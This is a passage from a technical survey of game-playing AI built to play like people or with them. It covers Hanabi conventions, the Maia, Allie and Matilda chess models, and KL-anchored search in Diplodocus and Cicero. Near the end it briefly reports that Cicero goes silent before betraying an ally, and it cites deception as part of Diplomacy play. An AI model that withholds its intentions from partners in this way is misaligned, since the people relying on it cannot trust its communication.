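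If the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the record, a lasting gap is evidence that the partner's choices carried extra information. It doesn't prove that the two share a convention, because a simple program that always plays the card it was hinted can produce a gap of 15.5 points if its partner hints at playable cards. A partner's hints can also carry extra information without producing a gap, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to fit will have a gap of exactly zero with any partner.

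### What people and programs scored

The data on human pairs came from 425 games that 155 people played on hanab.live, a website for Hanabi players. The games between people and programs came from an experiment that Eger and colleagues published in 2017, in which 228 participants played 2,040 games. Participants played each game with one of three programs, chosen at random. Outer gives the person hints that contain new information. Intentional chooses hints to prompt a particular action by the person. Full does the same and also interprets the person's hints as signals to play or discard. For the pairs of programs, Fukushima and colleagues simulated 4,900 games among seven programs that follow fixed rules.

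| Player and partner | Literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with person | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| Person with any of the three programs | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Person with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Person with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Person with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Program with program | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

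(Some gaps differ from the subtraction by 0.1 because of rounding.)

People in human pairs chose cards that looked very risky but rarely failed. A player who considered only the literal content, and so chose the card with the lowest literal failure probability, would have failed on 15.6% of the same turns, about three times as often. The hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so these players aren't typical, and the gap may well be smaller for casual players.

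Pairs of programs have a gap of −0.6 mainly because they play cautiously. In 81.7% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so the gap was zero whatever the partner meant. On the other plays, the gap was −3.5 for programs and +45.2 for human pairs. Some programs that learned by playing also have large gaps with copies of themselves, up to +21.7.

The differences between Full, Intentional and Outer are the most useful result for anyone building a partner. People chose cards with about the same literal risk in all three cases, but their plays failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. Outer's hints ruled out 39.0% of the possibilities across the whole hand, slightly more than the 36.5% for Full and 36.2% for Intentional. But only 43.5% of the cards that Outer pointed to were playable, compared with 57.4% for Full and 59.3% for Intentional. When people responded to a hint by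 playing a card at once, the play failed 30.8% of the time with Outer, 7.6% with Full and 8.3% with Intentional.

Differences between participants don't explain the contrast between Full and Outer. All 22 people who played at least three games with both had a larger gap with Full, by 19.7 points on average. Two very active participants supplied 53% of the human plays, but leaving them out hardly changes this result. They do affect the comparison between Full and Intentional. Full's lead of 3.9 points disappears when every participant counts equally, so Fukushima and colleagues don't rank the two.

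When people playing with programs played cards that no hint had pointed to, 84.3% of those plays failed, compared with 72.2% expected from the literal count. In human pairs, 22.3% failed, compared with 68.5% expected. One likely reason for the extra failures with programs is that a program that tends to hint at playable cards leaves the unplayable ones without hints, so a card without a hint is less likely to be playable than the count suggests. People seem to have missed that, or to have expected a human convention that the program didn't follow.

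Fukushima and colleagues warn that a larger gap does not by itself mean better cooperation. When Full made its own plays with human partners, its gap was +16.9 points, but 15.4% of the plays failed. Intentional and Outer almost never risked an uncertain card, so they had gaps of zero and almost no failures. Team scores don't follow the gap. People had their largest gap with Full but their highest average score with Intentional, 12.1 out of 25. Under the rule that a third failure reduces the score to zero, games between people and programs averaged 7.2 points, compared with 10.7 for pairs of programs. A player can widen the gap by taking more literal risks, but this is worth doing only if the plays gain more than the failures lose.

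The gap can also show what a human proxy has failed to learn. Fukushima and Puphal broke the same human games down by situation and found 193 plays in which someone, right after a colour hint about one card, played a different card that no hint had touched. If hints carried only their literal meaning, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The pattern matches the "finesse", a convention taught in the community, in which a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. Clones trained on human games kept the conventions that people share with learned programs but lost those that only people use, such as the finesse. A program tested only with clones could therefore score well but fail with a person who tries a finesse. Because such plays are only about 2% of the total, the problem might have little effect on an average score.

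### Help and synergy

A good score with a partner still leaves open whether the partner was needed. Ciancarini and Pareschi give two formulas that separate the questions. If P(H) is the person's performance alone, P(A) the program's alone and P(H+A) their performance together, then

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose a person scores 20% against an opponent, a program scores 90%, and the two together score 70%. Augmentation is 70 − 20 = +50 points, and synergy is 70 − 90 = −20 points. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Ciancarini and Pareschi, found a milder form of this pattern across many kinds of task. On average, people did better with AI help, but the combination did not beat the better of the person or the AI alone. When the aim is for the person to learn something, P(A), the program's score alone, has no sensible value, so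 only augmentation can be measured.

Chess researchers seldom test for synergy between people and AI. Ciancarini and Pareschi's core set of 84 lines of research, published from 2023 to 2026, includes 19 on hybrid systems, which combine people with programs or several programs with one another. Seven of the 19 evaluated synergy between people and AI. That count may be too high, because it includes studies that showed only that people did better with help, and no second person independently coded the whole set. None of the 28 lines of research on language models evaluated synergy with a person; 18 checked whether the model made legal moves or kept track of the board, and 16 examined how good its moves were.

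## Programs trained to play as people do

An engine with a limited search is easier to beat, but it doesn't make the mistakes a weaker human would make. Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg presented in 2020, comes closer to human play because it learned from human games. Newer programs of this kind predict more human moves correctly. Some also predict how long a person would think, when they would resign and how they would play with seconds left on the clock.

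### Why weakening an engine doesn't make it human-like

In the 2020 test, even the weakest version of Stockfish matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players. The versions with search depths of 11, 13 and 15 matched human moves about equally often, although they differ considerably in strength. The version with a depth of one matched them more often than the version with a depth of five. Reducing the search depth evidently weakens Stockfish in ways that have little to do with how people differ in skill.

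Limiting a chess engine's search depth makes it miss only what lies beyond a certain number of moves. No depth setting therefore reproduces the play of a person rated 1100, who may overlook a bishop that can take the queen next move, then carry out a familiar mating attack that takes four moves.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also tested eight versions of Leela from different stages of its self-play training. The best version matched 46% of players' moves, more than any version of Stockfish, but no version matched one level of player much better than another. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A half-trained Leela plays badly because it hasn't learned enough from its own games, and that seems to produce different mistakes from a human learner's.

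### Maia

Maia consists of nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from the 1100s to the 1900s. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in its band. Its input is the current position and the previous twelve moves, six by each side. Like Leela's network, it outputs a policy and a value, which here is the probability that the player to move will win. The rating isn't part of the input, so a user sets the level by choosing a network.

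Maia differs from AlphaZero mainly in its training target. AlphaZero's loss includes the term −Σ π log p, where p is the probability the network gives each move and π is the move's share of the search's visits. For Maia, π is in effect 1 for the move the human played and 0 for every other move, so the term reduces to −log p(human's move). Training therefore raises the probability of the moves that people at the chosen skill level tend to play, even if a move loses a queen.

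McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg left search out of Maia because even ten simulations lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. This is probably because search rejects natural-looking moves with a hidden flaw, and people often play those moves. Removing the record of earlier moves lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

At best, a Maia network predicted just under 53% of players' moves. Each network did best on players at or near the level it had learned from, which no version of Stockfish or Leela had managed across the range. Even the worst pairing, Maia 1900 predicting players rated 1100, was 46% accurate, equal to the best result of Stockfish or Leela at any level. Maia also predicted people's serious mistakes better than Leela did. However, the levels have much in common, since any two of the networks compared chose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions.

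### One network for all ratings

Because the nine networks learned separately, their predictions aren't very consistent from one rating level to the next. For the same position, they may predict that players rated 1300 and 1500 will find the right move but players rated 1400 will blunder. People improve more steadily than that. Such predictions give little help to a learner who wants to know which mistakes to work on next.

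*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input, sorted into eleven bands. The network converts the position into a set of features. Attention layers then determine how much each feature affects the processing of the others, and the two ratings adjust those weights. The predictions for a position can therefore change with the strength of the player or the opponent. Games between unevenly matched players are rare on Lichess, so Tang and colleagues overrepresented them in training.

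The Maia-2 paper measured consistency by counting the positions in which the predicted probability of the correct move rises with rating throughout. The original Maia met this standard in 1% of a random sample and Maia-2 in 27%. On the paper's own test set, Maia-2 matched 53.25% of human moves, compared with 51.39% for the best single Maia network. But anyone using the original Maia would pick the network that suits the player. Choosing the best of the three tested networks for each of three skill groups gives 52.4%, so the gain in accuracy is closer to 0.8 points. For a teaching tool, the improvement in consistency probably matters more.

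### Maia-3 and the current accuracies

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate unit. The network adjusts the attention between squares to suit the position, so a rook's square can be closely linked to a distant square on the same file. Maia-3, the version trained on human games, takes both players' ratings as input, along with the current position and the seven before it.

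Their comparison uses 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Zhang and colleagues had assembled this test set for Allie.

| Model | Move-matching accuracy | Adjustable numbers in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
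| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 5 million |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million |

The figure for the original Maia may be too low. The 2020 design took earlier moves as input, but Zhang and colleagues, like Monroe and colleagues, describe Maia as having no access to them. If the test left those moves out, Maia lost an input that added about 3 points in 2020.

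Leela now uses the Chessformer design too, which added more than 100 Elo points to its playing strength. Its network learns from games that Leela plays against itself. The same kind of network can imitate club players or help to beat Stockfish, depending on which games it learns from and whether it guides a search.

Earlier moves help predict the next one because people follow plans and have habits. Maia-3's accuracy improved substantially as the number of past positions rose from none to seven, but increasing it to 31 brought no significant gain. Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, measured the effect on 1.1 million positions with a small model built for rapid games. With only the position and the ratings, the model matched 47.6% of moves. Adding the last twenty moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding information about time raised it to 55.2%. Tarun Kumar S also reports higher accuracy than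 Maia-2, but this comparison can't settle which model is better because Maia-2's figure comes from its original paper, which used different positions.

*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) lets a user describe in words the kind of player to imitate. Siu and Istead kept a Leela network fixed and added a language model that adjusts its choices to suit a written request, such as a certain rating or opening. On their own test of such requests, the system's top choice matched the human move 55.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for Allie, which can't read the requests. The Leela network's stronger play sometimes partly returned, as when Siu and Istead asked for ratings far below those in the training games. Small changes in the wording of a request could also change the moves noticeably.

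Models of individual players must learn from limited data, because most people haven't played millions of games. As Monroe and colleagues recount, researchers showed in 2021 that a program can identify a player from a few games. A year later, some of the same researchers improved their predictions of individual players by continuing a model's training on each person's games. Maia4All, from 2025, works with only a few games because it builds its description of a new person from prototype players.

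### Thinking time as a guide to search

Without search, Allie did badly against strong players, who calculate more. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Allie to predict how long a person would think, and used this prediction to decide how much Allie should search.

Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, as a language model processes a text as a sequence of words. It learned from 91 million blitz games. At each point it predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it, and the result of the game. Resignation counts as a possible move. Allie would resign in 86.4% of the positions where a person resigned and in 0.1% of those where the person played on. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70.

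If t is the predicted thinking time in seconds, then

number of simulations = c · t, rounded down

where c is a constant that makes the average come to 50 simulations per position. If c were 10, an obvious recapture with a predicted time of half a second would get 5 simulations, and a decision with a predicted time of twenty seconds would get 200.

Against online players rated 1000 to 2600, this version had an average skill gap of 49 Elo points, compared with 80 for a version that always used 50 simulations and did the same amount of computing overall. The difference was greatest against the strongest players. Against those rated 2500, Allie performed at 2528 with variable search, 2318 with fixed search and 2136 without search. The two versions with search matched human moves equally often, so by that measure the extra strength didn't make Allie's moves less human-like. Zhang and colleagues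 tested five systems in about 1,500 games each, and the results at particular rating levels rest on even fewer games.

Search reduced Maia's accuracy but not Allie's. The two experiments used different networks and search settings, so they don't show which of these caused the difference.

### Copying mistakes at the right rate

A model can predict moves well and still blunder too rarely. Suppose that in some position 55% of players recapture a piece and 15% make each of three different blunders. A perfect model predicts exactly these probabilities. If it always plays the most likely move, it matches 55% of players but never blunders. If it instead picks a move at random according to the probabilities, it blunders as often as people do but matches a player's move only 37% of the time (0.55² + 3 × 0.15²).

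The same trade-off appears in real data. On Siu and Istead's version of the Allie blitz test, Allie's top choice matched the human move 56.4% of the time, while a random draw from its probabilities would match 44.1%. Tarun Kumar S says that every earlier imitation model predicts too few blunders and calls this intrinsic to learning from human games. The example suggests that the problem comes partly from how a program picks a move from its probabilities.

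Another part comes from missing information, especially about the clock. The training data for Maia and Maia-3 excluded moves made in severe time trouble. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (Dziwniel and Lu, 2026) keeps the Chessformer design and adds the time control, both players' remaining time and the time spent on each of the last eight single moves.

Their largest model was 1.34 percentage points more accurate overall than Maia-3 on about 1.49 million positions from games played in May 2026. The lead was 4.92 points when players had less than 5% of their starting time left. Much of the overall advantage comes from conditions that Maia-3's training left out. On blitz positions without time trouble, which Maia-3 was built for, the lead was only 0.42 points.

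Dziwniel and Lu trained two smaller models on the same data in the same way, but gave only one of them information about time. Comparing the two gives a fairer estimate of what the clock adds. The model with the clock was 0.73 points more accurate overall and 2.45 points more accurate in severe time trouble.

They then sampled moves from both models' probabilities and compared blunder rates. In severe time trouble, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4% and the one without it on 9.5%. When the researchers kept the positions the same but changed the clock input to show plenty of time, the first model's blunder rate fell to 9.0%. The model without clock information had to learn an average of calm and hurried play, so it played slightly too badly when people had time and too well when they didn't.

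Access to the clock also helps a program pace its moves as people do. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. The model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds, and the one without it predicted 3.1. An opponent that pauses for three seconds when time is that short is easy to recognise as a machine, even if it plays the move a person would.

### Whether the play seems human to people

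Dziwniel and Lu haven't tested their model with people, and neither have Siu and Istead. Zhang and colleagues did ask Allie's opponents what they thought of it. Many liked it, and one contrasted its "human-reasonable moves" with the absurd mistakes of a weakened Stockfish. But players repeatedly complained that Allie blundered late in the game and sometimes thought for a long time when only one move made sense.

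The complaint about late blunders and the accuracy figures may both be correct, even though Allie predicts human moves better towards the end of a game. Many late moves are easy to predict, so a model can match most of them and still spoil the game with one strange mistake. That mistake may be the only move the opponent remembers, but it has very little effect on an average over thousands of positions.

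The players' opinions are also limited as evidence, because everyone knew that Allie was a program. People who expect a machine may notice pauses and blunders that they would forgive in a person. Zhang and colleagues suggest a Turing test, in which players wouldn't know whether they faced a program or a person of similar strength. Until someone runs one, the evidence that these programs seem human consists mostly of how often their moves match people's and of favorable comments from players.

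### How Maia-2 imitates a weaker player

The same Maia-2 network plays at every level, and only the rating input changes. At a low rating, the network might not represent important facts about the position, such as a threat to the queen, or it might still represent them but give them less weight when choosing a move. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which happens.

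They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting but plays the best move from some higher setting upward. They also listed 172 facts that a program can check from the board, including threats to particular pieces and king safety. For each fact, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal numbers whether the fact is true.

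The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating Maia-2 was set to play at. Probes trained at one rating also worked at the others. The information about threats was therefore still present when Maia-2 was set to play like a beginner.

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether this information was enough to find better moves. They froze all of the network except its output layer, which converts the internal numbers into move probabilities, and retrained that layer to choose the best move, separately for each of 71 facts. On new positions, with the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. It still reached 80.0% when the new layer had trained only on internal numbers from the highest rating setting. A layer trained for one fact generally didn't help in positions that depended on another, so the retraining hadn't produced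 a better all-round player.

These results favour the explanation that Maia-2 plays worse at low ratings because it uses the same information differently. However, the positions were chosen because the move changes with the rating, so the figures give little evidence of how much Maia-2 could improve in ordinary games. The 172 facts describe the current board and leave out long plans. Retraining the output layer shows that better moves were recoverable, but not how Maia-2 normally produces the worse ones. Jiao and colleagues don't claim to have found the only mechanism.

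It hardly matters why a practice opponent leaves its queen hanging, but a pupil's reason for making the same move matters a good deal to a teacher. The pupil may never have noticed the threat, or may have noticed it and miscalculated. The teacher can't tell which of these happened from a model that only predicts the move, even when the prediction is correct.

### Why a human-like program isn't yet a strong partner

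An imitation program set to a rating of 1500 helps its partner roughly as much as a player with that rating would. A higher setting gives better moves, but the training games limit how strong the program can get. Even Allie, which matches online players rated 2500 in blitz, is far weaker than Leela. Most online games are also fast, so researchers have much less data on how people play when they have time to think.

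Besides strength, another problem is that Maia-2, Maia-3 and Allie learned from games between two opponents, which contain no examples of a player choosing a move because a weaker teammate will have to follow it up. Maia-2 can adjust to an opponent's rating but has no input for a partner's. This may partly explain why plain Maia didn't beat Leela's team in Hamade and colleagues' experiments, even though it closely resembled its partner.

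Imitation does provide the predictions of human moves that a strong partner needs. In the earlier example of moves A and B, the engine chose badly because it had no estimate of how often its partner would find the right continuation. Maia can estimate that probability from the position and the partner's rating. A stronger program can use the estimate when it chooses a move, or train with Maia standing in for the weaker player.

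## Keeping strong play close to human play

An imitation model such as Maia plays like people but no better than they do, while a stronger engine doesn't play like them. A program can fall between the two by looking for strong moves with a penalty for departing from the moves people make. Jacob and colleagues tested this idea in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi. They call the imitation-learned policy the anchor policy because the penalty keeps the program close to it. Earlier programs had used similar penalties for other purposes. The StarCraft II program AlphaStar, for example, was trained with one to help it explore and keep its strategies varied.

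### The formula

Suppose a program has to choose a probability π(a) for each move a in some position. Q(a) is the value of the move, and τ(a) is the probability the anchor policy gives it. The program maximises

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(π‖τ)

The sum is the expected value of the program's move. The number λ (lambda) sets the price of departing from human play, as measured by the KL divergence. The best choice is

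π*(a) = τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

Z only makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other choice does better, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for Q(a):

Q(a) = λ · [log π*(a) − log τ(a) + log Z]

Substituting this for Q(a) in the quantity to be maximised makes the log τ(a) terms cancel, which leaves

λ · log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*)

The program's choice doesn't affect λ · log Z. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π*.

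Suppose a position has two moves, and the anchor gives the human move a probability of 0.9 and the engine move 0.1. If the human move has a 0.50 chance of winning and the engine move 0.60, the odds of choosing the engine move over the human move are (0.1 / 0.9) · exp(0.10 / λ).

| λ | Probability of the engine move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 23% |
| 0.02 | 94% |

At λ = 1 the program plays almost exactly as people do, and at 0.02 it nearly always takes the better move. If the anchor gives all moves the same probability, the formula becomes an older model from economics, in which people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The anchor adds to that model what the program has learned about which moves people tend to consider.

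### Chess and Go

Monte Carlo tree search already does something similar, because its bonus for rarely visited moves depends on the policy. Jacob and colleagues rely on a 2020 result by Grill and colleagues, who showed that the distribution of visits across moves approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty. The penalty's weight, λ, is roughly c / √N, where c is the search's exploration constant and N is the number of visits. For c = 2 and 49 visits, λ is about 0.29, on a scale of values from −1 to 1.

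The penalty in tree search uses KL(τ‖π) instead of KL(π‖τ), which would change the engine move's probabilities in the example to 11%, 32% and 82%. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in practice.

To make the search human-like, Jacob and colleagues guided it with Maia's policy and values, using 50 visits per move. For Go, they trained a similar network on about 73,000 professional games. They then varied c and measured how often the search matched human moves and its win-share against the same network without search.

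| c | Maia 1900: accuracy | Maia 1900: win-share | Go: accuracy | Go: win-share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

From c = 10 down to c = 1, search made the program both stronger and better at predicting people. The only setting that added strength but reduced accuracy was c = 0.5. The gains in accuracy are small but well outside the margin of error, and the gains in strength are large. A win-share of 88% is a lead of roughly 350 Elo points.

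McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that even ten search simulations made Maia less accurate. Jacob and colleagues used the same Maia networks with different search settings, so the earlier loss of accuracy probably came from the settings and not from search itself.

Search likely helps because strong players calculate ahead, and a network without search misses part of what they find. The best setting improved Maia 1100's accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 for Maia 1900. For Maia 1900, the gain grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to about 2 points in games with fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move, though the last figure comes from few games. Jacob and colleagues didn't test any of these programs against people, so the win-shares show only how much search adds to the network.

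### Diplomacy and piKL-hedge

Tree search doesn't work in Diplomacy, where all players reveal their orders at once and the value of an order depends on what the others have written. Jacob and colleagues therefore added the penalty to hedge, a standard algorithm for approximating an equilibrium. The result, piKL-hedge, works as follows on each turn:

1. The program draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the imitation policy.
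2. It assigns probabilities to each player's candidates and draws one set of orders per player.
3. A value network trained on human games estimates the results. For every player, the program also works out how each of the other candidates would have done against the orders the rest had drawn. Q(a) is the average result of candidate a so far.
4. The program updates each player's probabilities so that they are proportional to exp{[Q(a) + λ · log τ(a)] / (κ + λ)}.
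5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 several hundred times, averages the probabilities over all rounds and draws its own orders from the average.

The number κ damps the reaction to the first few rounds and shrinks as the rounds go on. Once κ is negligible, the expression in step 4 becomes τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), the formula derived above.

To measure strength, Jacob and colleagues seated one program with six copies of the imitation policy. An even score is again 14.3%.

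| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| No penalty | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the program predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation policy did and was clearly stronger. At λ = 0.001, it both scored higher and predicted people's orders better than search without a penalty. A light penalty probably raises the score because the program applies it to all seven players in its calculation. Without the penalty, the program prepares for orders that human-like players seldom give.

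Testing against six copies of the imitation policy favours a program that expects human-like orders. In a mixed pool of eight programs, its lead over unpenalised search was only 32.9% to 31.3%. Unlike in chess and Go, search never clearly predicted people better than imitation alone. Programs trained by self-play were far worse at predicting people. DORA, which learned without human games, matched 29.1% of human orders, and a version that started from human games matched 37.8%.

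### Diplodocus and its tournament against people

piKL-hedge treats every player as equally attached to human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single λ with a range of values and called the result DiL-piKL, for "distributional lambda". In every round, the program draws a λ for each player, with equal chances of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and uses it in step 4. A high λ represents someone who plays by habit, and a low one represents someone who looks hard for the best orders.

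When the rounds are over, the program chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. An advantage of 0.001 in expected score then multiplies the odds of a set of orders by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. At λ = 0.1, the same advantage changes the odds by 1%. The program therefore predicts that other players will follow human habits, but those habits have little effect on its own choice. On the opening turn, it instead uses λ = 0.01 to get more varied and human-like openings.

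Bakhtin and colleagues also used DiL-piKL in training. They kept most of DORA's self-play procedure but calculated the equilibrium with DiL-piKL, using the same human anchor throughout. The value network therefore learned what positions are worth when strong but human-like players continue from them. A value network based on plain imitation misvalues positions that need accurate defence, because the imitation policy blunders there more often than people do.

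The resulting program, Diplodocus, has two versions. Diplodocus-High used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 in training, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1. Diplodocus-High kept predicting human orders well as its scores improved. Without the penalty, even a program that started from human data drifted away from human play during training.

Both versions played in the tournament in which DORA did poorly. It had 200 games and 62 human participants.

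| Program | Games | Average score | Rank by Elo among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

BRBot had learned the best reply to the plain imitation policy. The person ranked second averaged 25% over 13 games, with a standard error of 6 points. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these error margins are too wide to prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even than BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over BRBot was much clearer in a pool of programs, where the Diplodocus versions scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%. The comparison with DORA is the most informative about compatibility because the two programs shared most of their training procedure.

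In the blind review where DORA did badly, all three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest player and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, while another called it very weak because it kept abandoning its position for risky adventures. One expert complained that Diplodocus-High kept proposing an alliance to a player who had already declined. Another thought Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, which sometimes wasted the trust it had built. The penalty makes individual orders look familiar but doesn't make a program keep track of a relationship over many turns.

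### Cicero and the limits of good orders

Cicero, which plays the version of Diplomacy where players exchange messages, also plans with piKL. Its anchor policy predicts orders from the conversation as well as the board, so if Italy promises to leave Austria alone, Cicero can take the promise into account. Cicero then plans orders for itself and for the player it is writing to, and a language model writes messages that fit those orders.

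*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirms that Cicero can win most of its games but concludes that it hasn't mastered communication and persuasion. According to the paper, a player who had mastered them would keep words and actions consistent and could discuss single moves, wider strategy and alliances. They would also use messages to persuade, negotiate and deceive. Good orders can make up for clumsy messages, so winning is weak evidence that a program communicates well. Cicero's language model dates from 2022, so a program with a newer one may well do better.

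Anchoring a program's orders to human play also doesn't directly limit what it writes in its messages. Cicero tends to go silent before it does something an ally would dislike, and it could do this even if its orders were perfectly human-like.

### Hanabi, with copies and with people

For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games from a website. Before each turn, their program samples hands it might be holding. It then plays the game out from each legal action, with the imitation policy moving for both players. The formula uses the average final score for each action as Q(a). The λ values are larger than in the other games because scores go up to 25.

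| λ | Human moves matched | Average score with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (search alone) | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

At λ = 2, the program lost about one point of accuracy but scored far more. The 8.8 overstates the benefit, though, because the programs in these games drew their moves at random from their probabilities, and the imitation policy occasionally made a blunder that ruined the game. When the imitation policy always played its most likely move, it scored 19.7. Search with λ = 0.5 scored 23.7 under the same rule, so the improvement is closer to four points.

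Search without a penalty scored lower than search with λ = 0.5. Each copy assumes that its partner will follow the imitation policy, which is false when the partner is also searching. The penalty keeps both copies close to the imitation policy, so the assumption is nearly true.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, developed the method further and tested it with people. They first combined penalised search with imitation to get a better model of human players at different skill levels. They then used reinforcement learning to train a program to play well with this model, with a penalty to keep its play human-like. During games, the program also ran a penalised search to handle situations that training hadn't covered.

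In one large experiment, the program played with strangers of varied skill and did better with them than human experts did. In another, experts played repeatedly with this program and with one trained simply as the best response to an imitation model, and they did better with the new program. These results matter more for compatibility than scores with simulated partners, because real partners may use conventions that an imitation policy has missed.

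### Matilda and the strongest players

In the methods so far, the designers choose λ or a range for it. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) instead trains a small network on human games to learn when to depart from an imitation model, Maia-3. Stockfish evaluates Maia-3's 16 most likely moves, and the network then raises or lowers their probabilities. The network initially makes no changes, and training adjusts it to better predict the moves people actually played. It can learn, for example, that a grandmaster will avoid a natural-looking move that loses a piece.

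On blitz games by players rated above 3000 on Lichess, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated 2500 to 2800, it rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, even with extra information about each player's style. The small gain is weak evidence of how those players think, because Carlson supplied Stockfish's evaluations in that range only for the slower rapid games, which made up a small share of the data.

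The improvement at the highest ratings seems to come from the engine. Carlson trained two smaller versions on the same data, one with Stockfish's evaluations and one without. At ratings above 3000, the evaluations reduced the negative log-likelihood by 9.6%, while the version without them was about 0.5% better than Maia-3. The evaluations helped most where the move Maia-3 rated most likely had a tactical flaw and the player chose another.

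Some of these players may secretly use engines, which would make an engine look good at predicting them. Carlson removed declared engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules, which left 105 players above 3000. Undetected cheating could still account for some of the gain, but a similar test in Go suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. Search improved predictions for professionals both in 2025 and in 2014–15, before AlphaGo beat Lee, but not for amateurs.

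Matilda predicts strong players' moves. Carlson hasn't tested it as a partner, but it could be a better anchor for one than Maia-3 at levels where Maia-3 has few games to learn from.

### When the anchor or lambda is wrong

An anchor can give a good move far too little probability. Suppose it gives 0.999 to an ordinary move worth 0.50 and 0.001 to a move that wins outright and is worth 1. At λ = 0.1, the formula plays the winning move only 13% of the time. At 0.02 it plays it almost always. In general, the expected value the program gives up compared with the best move is at most

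λ · log(1 / τ(best move))

This holds because the program could always play the best move and incur exactly that penalty, and the formula never does worse than that. Jacob and colleagues prove a similar limit for equilibria in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the anchor gives a move zero probability, the limit is infinite and the program never plays the move, whatever λ is.

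Lowering λ helps only when the value network's estimates are accurate. If the network had wrongly rated that rare move as winning, the program with λ = 0.02 would have played a bad move that almost no person would consider. A smaller penalty can also make a program worse at predicting human moves. Maia 1100's accuracy fell from 51.1% without search to 47.4% with search at c = 0.5.

No single λ suits every case. λ is in the same units as the scores, so multiplying all scores by 25 without changing λ makes the penalty 25 times weaker. The best setting also depends on the players. Of the settings tried, c = 5 best predicted players rated 1100, while c = 2 best predicted those rated 1900. A λ that predicts people well is not necessarily the right one for choosing the program's own moves, as Diplodocus shows.

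An anchor trained on many people can be wrong about each of them. Suppose half the players in a Hanabi community use a certain hint to mean "play this card", and the other half use it to mean "keep this card". The anchor will predict an even split, although each partner follows one rule consistently. Jacob and colleagues found a related problem when a person did something the imitation policy would never do: an exact calculation of the hidden cards could rule out every possible hand. They switched to an approximate model of the cards, and when none of its sampled hands fitted the game, the program used the imitation policy without search.

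More human games would improve many anchors, but few cooperative tasks have as many as 236,000 recorded games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* calls for methods that make better use of limited human data.

Even a perfect anchor covers only the program's own move, and the partner still has to follow it up. In the earlier example, suppose people choose moves A and B equally often and λ is 0.1. With the engine's values of 80% for A and 70% for B, the formula plays A 73% of the time. If the values account for the partner's likely mistakes, they become 50% and 67%, and the formula plays B 85% of the time. The penalty is the same in both calculations, so the program can choose well for this partner only if its values account for how the partner will play.

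## Training a strong player for a weaker partner
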